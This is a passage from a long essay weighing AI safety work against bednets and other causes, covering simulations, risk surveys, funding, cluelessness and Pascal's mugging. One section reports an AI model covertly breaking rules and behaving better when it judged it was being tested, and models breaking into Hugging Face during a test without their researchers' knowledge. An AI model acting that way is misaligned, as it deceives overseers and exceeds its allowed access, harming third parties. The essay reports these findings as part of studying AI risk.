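Advanced civilisations might create such people by simulating their own past or the history of other planets. Tomasik (2016), the author of the essay that discusses Hanson's penalty, argues that this possibility makes helping beings now much more important relative to shaping the far future. His argument measures experience in years of ordinary human life and uses five quantities:

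- *N* is the amount of experience in the far future of a typical civilisation.
- *E* is the amount on Earth in the next century or two.
- *F* is the share of *N* that consists of detailed simulations of planets about to settle space.
- *T* is how much more it matters to affect a year of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control.
- *D* is a discount for how much harder it is to help the far future reliably.

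For each real planet like ours there are then *N* × *F*/*E* simulated ones. A simulation of the whole later history of a civilisation would need a planet-sized computer for every planet-sized computer in it, so Tomasik assumes that most simulations end early. Work on the far future achieves nothing in those. Helping somebody now does good in all of them, and since the simulated copies of a person think exactly as that person does, they all make the same choice. Adding up the effects over every copy, real and simulated, gives the value of far-future work relative to near-term work:

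*T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*).

If there are no simulations, *F* is zero and the ratio grows with *N* without limit. Simulations cap the ratio at *T* × *D*/*F*, however large the future is, because a bigger future also contains more simulated people whom near-term help would reach.

Tomasik guesses 10,000 for *T*, one in a thousand for *D* and one in a million for *F*, which makes far-future work ten million times as important as short-term work. Without simulations, the ratio would be 10³¹ if *E*/*N* is 10⁻³⁰. The simulation argument therefore cuts the ratio by a factor of 10²⁴, but far-future work is still far more important. The two would tie if, for instance, detailed simulations made up 1% of all future experience and *T* were only ten. Tomasik had in mind attempts to change a future civilisation's values. He allows that work to prevent extinction may need a smaller discount than his *D*,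 because drifting values are less likely to undo survival.

The obvious reply is that a person who might be real should act as if they are, because their actions matter so much only if they are real. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's joke that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon, even though most people who think so are in mental institutions. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to Bostrom a roughly 20% credence in the simulation hypothesis, which would reduce the far future's value by only a fifth.

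Tomasik answers that the reply treats a person as just one of their copies. If all the copies choose together, near-term help has astronomical effects too. The size of the discount therefore depends on a dispute in decision theory. It is fixed if a person counts only what their own body causes, but grows with *N* if they count what every copy causes.

On Tomasik's way of counting, even a small chance that such simulations exist is enough to keep his ratio far below 10³¹. A 1% chance raises it from ten million to only about a billion. But the simulations would have to be very numerous, and Teruji Thomas argues in *Simulation Expectation* that the case for thinking we are simulated can be no stronger than the case for thinking that simulated people greatly outnumber everyone else. Future civilisations may have better uses for their computers, or moral objections to recreating the wars and famines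 of the past. Near-term help also benefits simulated people only if they are sentient. Those who reach the largest totals by counting digital minds already accept that such people can be sentient, so the argument is hardest for them to dismiss.

Yudkowsky accepts that simulations could dilute a person's influence, but notes that a great deal might remain. If there are 10²⁰ simulations of this moment for each real one, and 10²⁴ lives depend on the real one, the average across all of them is still 10,000 lives.

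### Other civilisations

If humanity died out, other civilisations might settle the same stars. Suppose they would eventually fill 99% of the space that humans could have used, with lives just as good. Human extinction would then reduce the total by only 1%. This discount tends to grow with the size of the region, so it affects an estimate that includes every reachable galaxy more than one that stops at the Solar System. This is one reason why Bostrom limited his count to a single supercluster.

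But on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, bednets come out ahead only if the share that nobody else would use is less than one part in 40 trillion. Almost nothing is known about alien life, so such confidence is hard to justify. The *Bayesian Investor Blog* made this point about Bostrom's argument in 2007. Its author agreed that the conclusion would fail if the universe were very probably already occupied, but had found no plausible argument for a probability that high. The newcomers would also have to arrive soon by cosmic standards, or most of the Sun's energy would be wasted before they came. And their lives might be worse than ours, in which case keeping humanity alive would do more good than the simple count suggests.

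Aliens matter more to the comparison between AI and other dangers. If an unfriendly superintelligence kept them out, as one of Christiano's readers feared, and its own future were worth nothing, the 99% they would have used would also be lost. An asteroid would leave that share to them. Asteroid detection would then be worth a hundredth of its original estimate, while AI safety would keep its full value.

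## How much a unit of effort changes the outcome

However many lives are at stake, an extra hour or dollar of AI safety work does good only if it makes the bad outcome less likely. That change in probability is the product of three factors:

- the probability of catastrophe without the work
- the share of that probability that the whole field can remove
- the fraction of the field's achievement that one more person or dollar adds.

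Suppose the risk is 10%, the field can remove a tenth of it, and its members will put in 20,000 years of work before the matter is decided. If one more year of work does half as much as the average year, it adds 1/40,000 of what the field achieves. It then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/40,000, or 1 in 4 million. Even if only the 8 billion people alive today count, that saves 2,000 lives in expectation. These inputs are invented. If the risk is 0.1% instead, the same year of work saves 20 lives in expectation.

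### The chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest round, from December 2024, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. A year earlier the median had been 5%.

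AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. They disagreed widely. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 70%.

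In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a different question to a standing panel of experts and to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the expert panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The medians below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

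| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The two questions cover different events. A war that AI helped to start could kill a tenth of humanity and leave civilisation standing, which would count under the Forecasting Research Institute's question but not under AI Impacts'. Only AI Impacts' question would count a superintelligence that took all power without killing many people. Neither question isolates unfriendly superintelligence, and the institute's forecasters also considered engineered germs, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation. The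 estimates also depend heavily on the threshold. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050.

Some people inside the industry give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% in September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

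Williams's condition raises a problem for all these numbers. Most forecasters presumably expect some safety work and some regulation, as one of Hanania's readers remarked, so their figures understate the risk in a world with neither. Someone deciding whether to join the field can start from the stated figure, but must then estimate how much of the remaining risk further work would remove.

### Doubts about the estimates

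There are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate the risk of one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily wipe people out with a virus, because making one takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and one error ruins the result.

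Xing's objection is more useful than Khlaaf's because it concerns a mechanism people can investigate. But it lowers the estimate of total risk only to the extent that the estimate depended on viruses. Khlaaf's demand is hard to meet for any unprecedented event, and it applies equally to a confident prediction that nothing will go wrong.

Other critics object to the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined an invitation to the 2023 survey because many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). When a team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the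 existential threat of AI?*).

That result is compatible with a median of 10%, since a person can take extinction seriously and still worry more about things they expect to happen. Portfolio notes that even among AI Impacts' respondents, 83% saw the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the extinction question produced similar medians in 2023, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The completion rate addresses concerns about people who gave up halfway, but not about people like Dietterich, who never began. Such people could be a large part of the nine in ten who don't reply.

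The answers also depend heavily on wording. The researchers' median forecast was 2042 for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. Changing the question from tasks to jobs moved their forecast by 56 years, so they probably can't distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% one.

Discussion doesn't settle much either. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried forecasters looked together for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They started roughly 20 percentage points apart and hardly moved, and they expected one of the best questions they found to close the gap by about one point. (Kauk also asked 241 language models, whose median was 10%. He thinks they probably echo published polls, so their agreement is no independent confirmation.)

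A reasonable person could therefore put the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction anywhere from well under 1% to well over 10%. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% looks cautious compared with the medians, but it isn't absurd.

### Whether safety work succeeds

Researchers can sometimes measure progress on a particular fault. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that the model behaved better when it classified the situation as a test, so some of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

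Later incidents gave reason to take that caveat seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running it. Other developers soon admitted to similar incidents. OpenAI says its newest model is safer than earlier ones, but an analyst quoted by Insider.gr says it may be less transparent, which would make that claim harder to check.

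These incidents show that developers did not reliably control systems well short of a superintelligence, but not that the problem is insoluble. Investigators found out what had happened, and engineers can study a failure that leaves everyone alive. A much more capable system might fail in a way that nobody could study afterwards.

Safety work also includes persuading companies and governments to hold back, and some have begun to. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign access to two models Anthropic had already released. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly calling for slower development and independent evaluators, and his counterpart at OpenAI, Sam Altman, had told staff he was open to slowing down. One company can restrain itself for a while, but a lasting agreement among rivals is more difficult,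 and an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of these risks if things carry on as they are. With "pragmatic mitigations", five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. This suggests that sensible measures would reduce the risks but not eliminate them. The survey counted harm as catastrophic from about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so it is only weak evidence about extinction.

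The Forecasting Research Institute's figures support a more hopeful guess. Experts put the risk by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly and 2% if it advances slowly, so if policy could slow AI from the rapid pace to the slow one, it might remove four fifths of the risk. The reduction could be much smaller, though, because the 2% may partly reflect cases where technical obstacles slow progress and leave AI too weak to do much harm.

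None of this evidence confirms or refutes the assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. It does make zero an implausible answer.

### What one more contributor adds

In 2017 the whole world spent about $9 million on AI safety, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021, the one large funder, Open Philanthropy, was spending less than $30 million a year. It is now called Coefficient Giving, and in 2025 it gave about $400 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin* has these figures for the five largest funders:

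| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grantmaking staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Including the smaller funders, the total is roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses. For instance, Longview's 2026 figure is double its total for the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because one funder passes it to another. The workforce has grown more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked in technical research.

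Expected giving for one year is now $1 billion, which would have taken Open Philanthropy more than thirty years to spend. If each doubling of spending achieves the same amount, an extra dollar does one thirty-third as much good at $1 billion a year as it did at $30 million. On the restricted estimate of future lives, $100 would then save 3 lives instead of 100, which is still about 120 times as many as it would save through bednets.

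For an altruist who counts only people alive today, the change could be decisive. At a 10% risk, Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions imply a cost of $125 per life. Multiplying that by 33 gives about $4,200, roughly the cost of saving a life with bednets. At a 5% risk, bednets save a life for less money.

The assumption may be too harsh. In 2021, researchers couldn't study today's systems, and few politicians wanted to hear their views. New opportunities may have appeared almost as fast as new money. Good judgement also seems scarcer than cash, given the staff numbers. If two people at the OpenAI Foundation have $250 million to give away, a third who can tell good projects from bad ones might add far more than another donor.

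The difference a job applicant makes also depends on who would otherwise be hired. If the next candidate would have done the work 90% as well, the person who gets the job adds only the remaining 10%, plus whatever the displaced candidate does elsewhere.

### How safety work can backfire

Some safety work may have sped up AI. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to align AI systems with what people want. The technique turned language models, which had only continued a text, into assistants that millions of people would use, and their success attracted money and competitors. Defenders of this work answer that companies wanted useful products and would soon have found the method anyway.

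The forecasts above give a rough idea of how much speed adds to the risk. If a project shifts one percentage point of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, it raises the risk by 1% of the difference between 10% and 2%, or 0.08 percentage points. To offset that when the total risk is 5%, the project would have to remove 1.6% of the total in some other way, which few individual projects could do.

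Concern about safety can also make a dangerous project respectable. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, hoping to influence how it handled safety. OpenAI went on to lead the AI race. Former OpenAI employees who wanted to be more careful founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's closest rivals. It is hard to say whether the world would be safer without these companies, since others less concerned about the danger might have taken their place. But safety-minded people helped to build them, and appeals to safety still serve to recruit people. An advertisement in Hanania's newsletter calls alignment perhaps the most important issue of our time and invites readers to join the effort at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

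A badly designed pause could hand the lead to companies that ignore it. If it stops the training of new models but not the production of chips, computing power accumulates, and whoever resumes training first can make a sudden leap that leaves little time to find faults. A pause that later seems unnecessary might also make another one harder to justify.

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. At 50% each way, the expected benefit is zero. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, however, even a 50.001% chance of helping and a 49.999% chance of harming, which nobody can tell apart, give an expected benefit of 20 trillion lives.

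### Cluelessness

Some philosophers conclude that we can't say whether the long-run effects of our actions are good or bad, a problem they call cluelessness. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper "Cluelessness" distinguishes a harmless form from a troubling one.

Greaves calls the harmless form of cluelessness about long-term effects "simple cluelessness". For example, helping a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which changes when some of them conceive children and so changes who lives for the rest of history. One of those people might be a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely to result from not helping. The unknown effects therefore cancel out, and the choice depends only on the benefit to the stranger.

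Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Bednets save children, which affects the size of later populations, and a larger population could bring more innovation or more strain on the environment. These considerations aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to think they cancel out. Similarly, supporters of AI safety work can explain how it might prevent an AI takeover, and critics can explain how it might hasten one, but there is no reason to give the two explanations equal weight.

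Andreas Mogensen draws a stronger conclusion in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He suggests that when evidence is this thin, a reasonable person may have a range of probabilities instead of one. He also finds plausible a rule that permits any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. Suppose the range for a safety project runs from lowering the risk by one in a million to raising it by one in two million. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, its expected value runs from a gain of 10¹⁸ lives to a loss of half that many. Neither the project nor doing nothing is better across the whole range, so the rule permits both.

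Mogensen argues that once we count long-run effects, we may be unable to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to sick children.

Mogensen's range covers only outcomes that people can describe. In a 2025 series of essays on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that many of the most important consequences are ones people have conceived of only very vaguely or not at all. A donor in 1900 couldn't have assigned a probability to AI takeover, and people today may be missing something equally large. We have no basis for assuming that the good and bad outcomes we're missing cancel out, because we don't know what they are. DiGiovanni concludes that someone who cares impartially about all consequences should suspend judgement about which acts are better overall.

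One reply is that people must act on some probability, so they should use their best guess, even if careful thought leaves it at 51%. The critics answer that the last few digits of such a guess come from mood and habit, and that 10²⁴ lives shouldn't depend on those digits.

Another reply to the cluelessness objection is that safety work has a clearer connection to the far future than most activities. Preventing an AI takeover changes which persistent state the world enters, whereas the long-run effects of bednets depend on many interacting births, migrations and elections. Greaves and MacAskill consider several forms of the objection and remain unpersuaded. The reply gives good support to the claim that a takeover by a hostile superintelligence would have lasting effects, which few people doubt, but it gives less support to particular projects, because it is uncertain whether a given grant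 makes a takeover more or less likely.

Cluelessness also affects every other cause, so it can't by itself make bednets a better choice than AI safety. To reach that conclusion, a person needs a reason to set the unknowable effects aside. Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called bracketing. Roughly, we ignore the beings whose fate we can't predict and choose what is best for those whose fate we can. A child who sleeps under a bednet clearly benefits, while we may have no idea how the bednet affects beings a million years from now. Bracketing fits how most people already give to charity, but an impartial altruist who adopts it has to act as though nearly everyone affected didn't count.

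The objection is weakest against work meant to gather information. A better test for deception in AI systems, or a study of whether a pause would help, might have unforeseen effects. But it could narrow the range of reasonable probabilities, which arguing about *N* will not do.

### AI safety against other causes

Even if safety work clearly helps, it is the most altruistic use of effort only if nothing else does more good. The most similar alternative is biosecurity. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of each expert's estimated risk of catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The median share was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. By these estimates, AI is at most about twice as dangerous as all other causes combined, a much smaller lead than the factor of 22 over pandemics in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. The comparison understates the danger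 of AI in one respect, since a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity would probably leave a civilisation able to recover, while a hostile superintelligence might not. The two causes also overlap, because AI could kill many people through an engineered germ.

Global health has the best evidence and depends least on guesses about the future, but animal welfare can look better per dollar. In 2019, Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that campaigns to make companies treat chickens better affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. The $4,000 that saves one child would improve at least 36,000 years of chicken life. If improving each of those years is worth even a hundredth of a year of human life, the total is at least 360 years, six times what the child gains. Anyone who gives chickens only a thousandth of that weight will prefer the bednets.

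Organisations that compare causes professionally reach different conclusions. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, puts AI first. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping the transition to human-level AI go well, because it thought such systems could arrive by 2030 and too few people were preparing. It also ranks engineered pandemics near the top of its list of pressing problems, with factory farming and easily preventable disease lower down. It judges problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they seem. Growth in funding has made AI less neglected, which weakens that part of the case for it.

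Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, and has no single ranking of them. Its public AI grants in 2025 made up roughly 40% of about $1 billion in total giving. It has long divided its money among causes favored by different moral outlooks, partly because it isn't sure which outlook is right and partly because the first grants in any area tend to do the most good. A donor who follows this policy can think that AI safety is the best cause and still fund hen welfare and bednets.

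In 2023, Rethink Priorities published models whose rankings depend on the user's own views on the chance of extinction, the length of the future and the moral weight of animals. Projects to reduce existential risk can rank far ahead for someone who maximises expected value, though they have a real chance of achieving nothing or doing harm. Campaigns to get hens out of cages do well under nearly every attitude to risk that Rethink Priorities tried.

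## Tiny probabilities of enormous value

A donor who maximises expected value will sometimes choose a project that almost certainly changes nothing. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 of AI safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, while $100 of bednets has about a 1 in 40 chance of saving a life. AI safety work has the higher expected value only because so many lives depend on avoiding catastrophe. Some people who accept the rest of the argument object to relying on such tiny probabilities, because the same reasoning seems to justify absurd choices.

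### Pascal's mugging

The best-known of these absurd choices comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number is far larger than 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on, with over seven trillion 3s.

Even though you would think the stranger was lying, his threat would be worth less than five dollars only if its probability were about as small as the number is large, and it's hard to justify a probability that low. He can name a gigantic number with a few symbols, so he can raise the stakes much faster than his story loses plausibility. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI built to follow expected value strictly would pay, because it would lack whatever makes people dismiss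 the threat.

Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth about one happy day to him. The mugger says he has magic powers and will repay the money with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. On average, he would gain 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over his wallet. The mugger promises only a finite reward, so Pascal can't reject the deal by rejecting infinite values, as critics of his wager about God can.

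Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies that a bigger promise deserves less trust. Bostrom's Pascal says much the same early in the dialogue, when he doubts a promise of 20,000 livres far more than a promise of 100. If trust falls at least as fast as the reward grows, the mugger cannot persuade Pascal by promising more. This discount works like Hanson's penalty, and it could also make Pascal ignore good evidence.

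Readers also replied to Yudkowsky that the stranger might just as well kill the people if you do pay, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they cancel only if they are exactly equally likely, and another reader pointed out that people keep their word slightly more often than chance.

### How AI safety differs

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour brings the story closer to existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague. The brewery that makes the local beer is developing the only vaccine, but the brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and the chance that a pint would make the difference at one in a million. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion, but ten quadrillion people could live in the future, so buying the stranger a pint saves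 ten lives on average.

The stranger then warns him that every choice he makes affects the risk of extinction. If he drives to the shops past a diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. A strict maximiser would have to worry about such risks on every trip.

The case for AI safety also multiplies a small probability by a vast number of future lives. But the catastrophe itself isn't a remote possibility, since informed estimates run from well under 1% to well over 10%. The probability becomes tiny only when we divide a large effort among its many contributors:

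| Contribution | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 1 trillion |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| A career worth $10 million of spending | 1 in 10 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry compares work on existential risk to voting. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The vote is worth $3,000 to the country on average. Few people would call voting for this reason a case of Pascal's mugging.

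We can test this comparison by asking what would happen if everyone contributed. A candidate may well win if all their supporters vote, but Yudkowsky's stranger would be no more likely to have magic powers if everyone on Earth gave him five dollars. AI safety falls between these cases. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, even spending the whole $1 billion has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk is 10% and the field can remove a tenth of it, the field as a whole lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100, and joining it is much more like voting.

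The comparison therefore helps people who think the risk is substantial and that safety work can reduce it, but not those who would fund the work at any odds because the future is so large. Yudkowsky himself has said that people worried about existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities. Voters also have better evidence, because they can check thousands of past elections to see how often one comes close to a tie.

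### The devil's tickets

Greaves and MacAskill give a simpler example of the problem. You can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives on average, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 will die. Most people would say it is permissible to save the 1,000.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is hard to find a general rule that allows this. In its story, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. You accept, and he keeps making similar offers. Each new ticket gives you ten times as many years as the previous one and has 99.9% of its chance of working.

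| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each exchange looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them you have given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Any theory for ranking gambles must do at least one of the following:

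- **Be reckless.** However good the sure thing and however tiny the chance, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better. Most writers now call this fanaticism.
- **Be timid.** Somewhere in the series, a slight fall in probability matters so much that no increase in the prize can make up for it.
- **Give up transitivity.** Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Without it, every ticket can be better than the one before, though the last isn't better than the first.

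Giving up transitivity can lose you money. If you prefer each new ticket to the previous one but prefer the first to the last, the devil can charge you a little for every exchange, charge you again to return to the first ticket, and then repeat the cycle.

Timidity is harder to accept in particular cases than in the abstract. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of running and saves 1,000 people if it does, and a timid theory implies that a 9.9% chance of saving more people would be no better, however many more. Someone then makes the machine plainly better: if it runs, it now saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. The next version saves 100,000 or 998, with the same probabilities. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Since each version was better than the last, this one must be better than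 the original, but the timid theory implies that it isn't.

Timid theories can also make your choices depend on what happens in places you can't affect. The simplest timid theories put an upper limit on value. On such a theory, if civilisations in remote galaxies had already brought the universe close to that limit, transforming the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people here would add almost no value.

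### In defence of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) concludes that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. People who reject it must refuse some attractive trades, like the devil's. They must also either let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much or treat choices with the same structure differently. For instance, they might choose a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over the certainty of saving one, but not if both numbers of people were a trillion times larger.

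Their choices can also depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. In some cases, they refuse the gamble even though they know they would prefer it once they learned what happened there, whatever it was.

Not everyone finds these drawbacks decisive. A cautious person can say that it's reasonable to take fewer risks when more is at stake, even if the choices otherwise have the same structure. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), arguing that decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can then put it aside without being irrational. This fairly describes how most people live, but a donor still can't tell from it whether 10²⁴ lives is already too many for the tool to work.

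Greaves and MacAskill give two replies to the charge of fanaticism. The first, which uses Beckstead and Thomas's results, is that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism might be too great. They are tentative about this and name fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

Their other reply is that the probabilities aren't extreme, at least for a whole society. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and no one calls cyclists fanatical for wearing helmets. The 1-in-100,000 reduction in risk that $1 billion buys is ten times larger than that. They admit that the reply is weaker for an individual, whose $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion. Their closest everyday example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they concede that people may wear seat belts for other reasons.

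The second reply is more useful to AI safety, because a consistent fanatic might not choose AI safety at all. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* compares saving one life with funding research into computers made of positronium, an unstable pairing of an electron with its antiparticle. Such computers have a minuscule chance of supporting infinitely many blissful lives. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories must rank any chance of an infinite reward above any finite good. A fanatic would then give up all 10²⁴ future lives for a slightly better chance of infinite value. They could still support AI safety if they thought a friendly superintelligence was the best way to look for infinite value, but their reason would no longer depend on the number of stars.

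Being unsure about fanaticism doesn't avoid the problem either. Some philosophers recommend treating moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximising expected utility across ethical theories. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who does this and gives fanaticism any credence at all has to act like a fanatic.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. But any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Ten more years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so the rule would ignore all of them.

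Applying the rule to individual contributions has strange results for AI. With a threshold of one in a million, a $100 donation counts for nothing, because it changes the risk by only one in a trillion. But ten million such donations make up the $1 billion that lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above the threshold. Under the rule, each donor would be justified in keeping money that the donors as a group would be right to give.

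Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ignores the very best and very worst outcomes, up to some small total probability, except to break ties. A one-in-a-million threshold would not exclude a catastrophe with a probability of 0.1%. Since the rule averages over the remaining outcomes, a small change in the chance of catastrophe keeps roughly its usual weight.

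Tail discounting can reduce the estimated value at stake, which may depend mostly on very unlikely possibilities, as Tarsney found. Someone who gives humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of settling space would have to leave those futures out. They might still expect 10¹⁴ lives on Earth, enough to keep AI safety ahead of bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions. But tail discounting is still a timid theory and has all the problems of such theories.

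### Limiting value

An upper limit on value defeats any Pascal's mugging, because beyond some point a bigger promise adds almost nothing. The implications for AI safety depend on how high the limit is. If $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one in a trillion, it does more good than $100 spent on bednets when the limit allows the whole future to be worth more than 25 billion present lives, and less good when the limit is lower.

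Such a limit is easier to believe for happiness than for suffering. The billionth happy planet may add little value, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that another year of misery is less bad because there has already been so much. People who give priority to preventing suffering could therefore accept a limit on how good the future can be and still face the same problem with tiny chances of enormous suffering.

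### Risk aversion

The kind of risk aversion in Jones's models gives each further benefit less weight. It stops the devil only if the weights fall so fast that their sum has a limit. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory doesn't change the value of the benefits, but gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. This doesn't prevent fanaticism by itself. If the theory reduces the weight of a one-in-a-million chance to one in a trillion, a prize a million times larger makes up the difference.

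Risk aversion can still change which risks look most important. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024) that risk aversion counts against trying to secure a long future. Most work that makes a long happy future more likely also makes a long miserable one somewhat more likely. This is acceptable in terms of expected value if the probability of the happy future rises more. Pettigrew shows that, with the same probabilities and values, a risk-averse rule can favour hastening extinction. He presents this as a challenge to longtermists, not as a recommendation.

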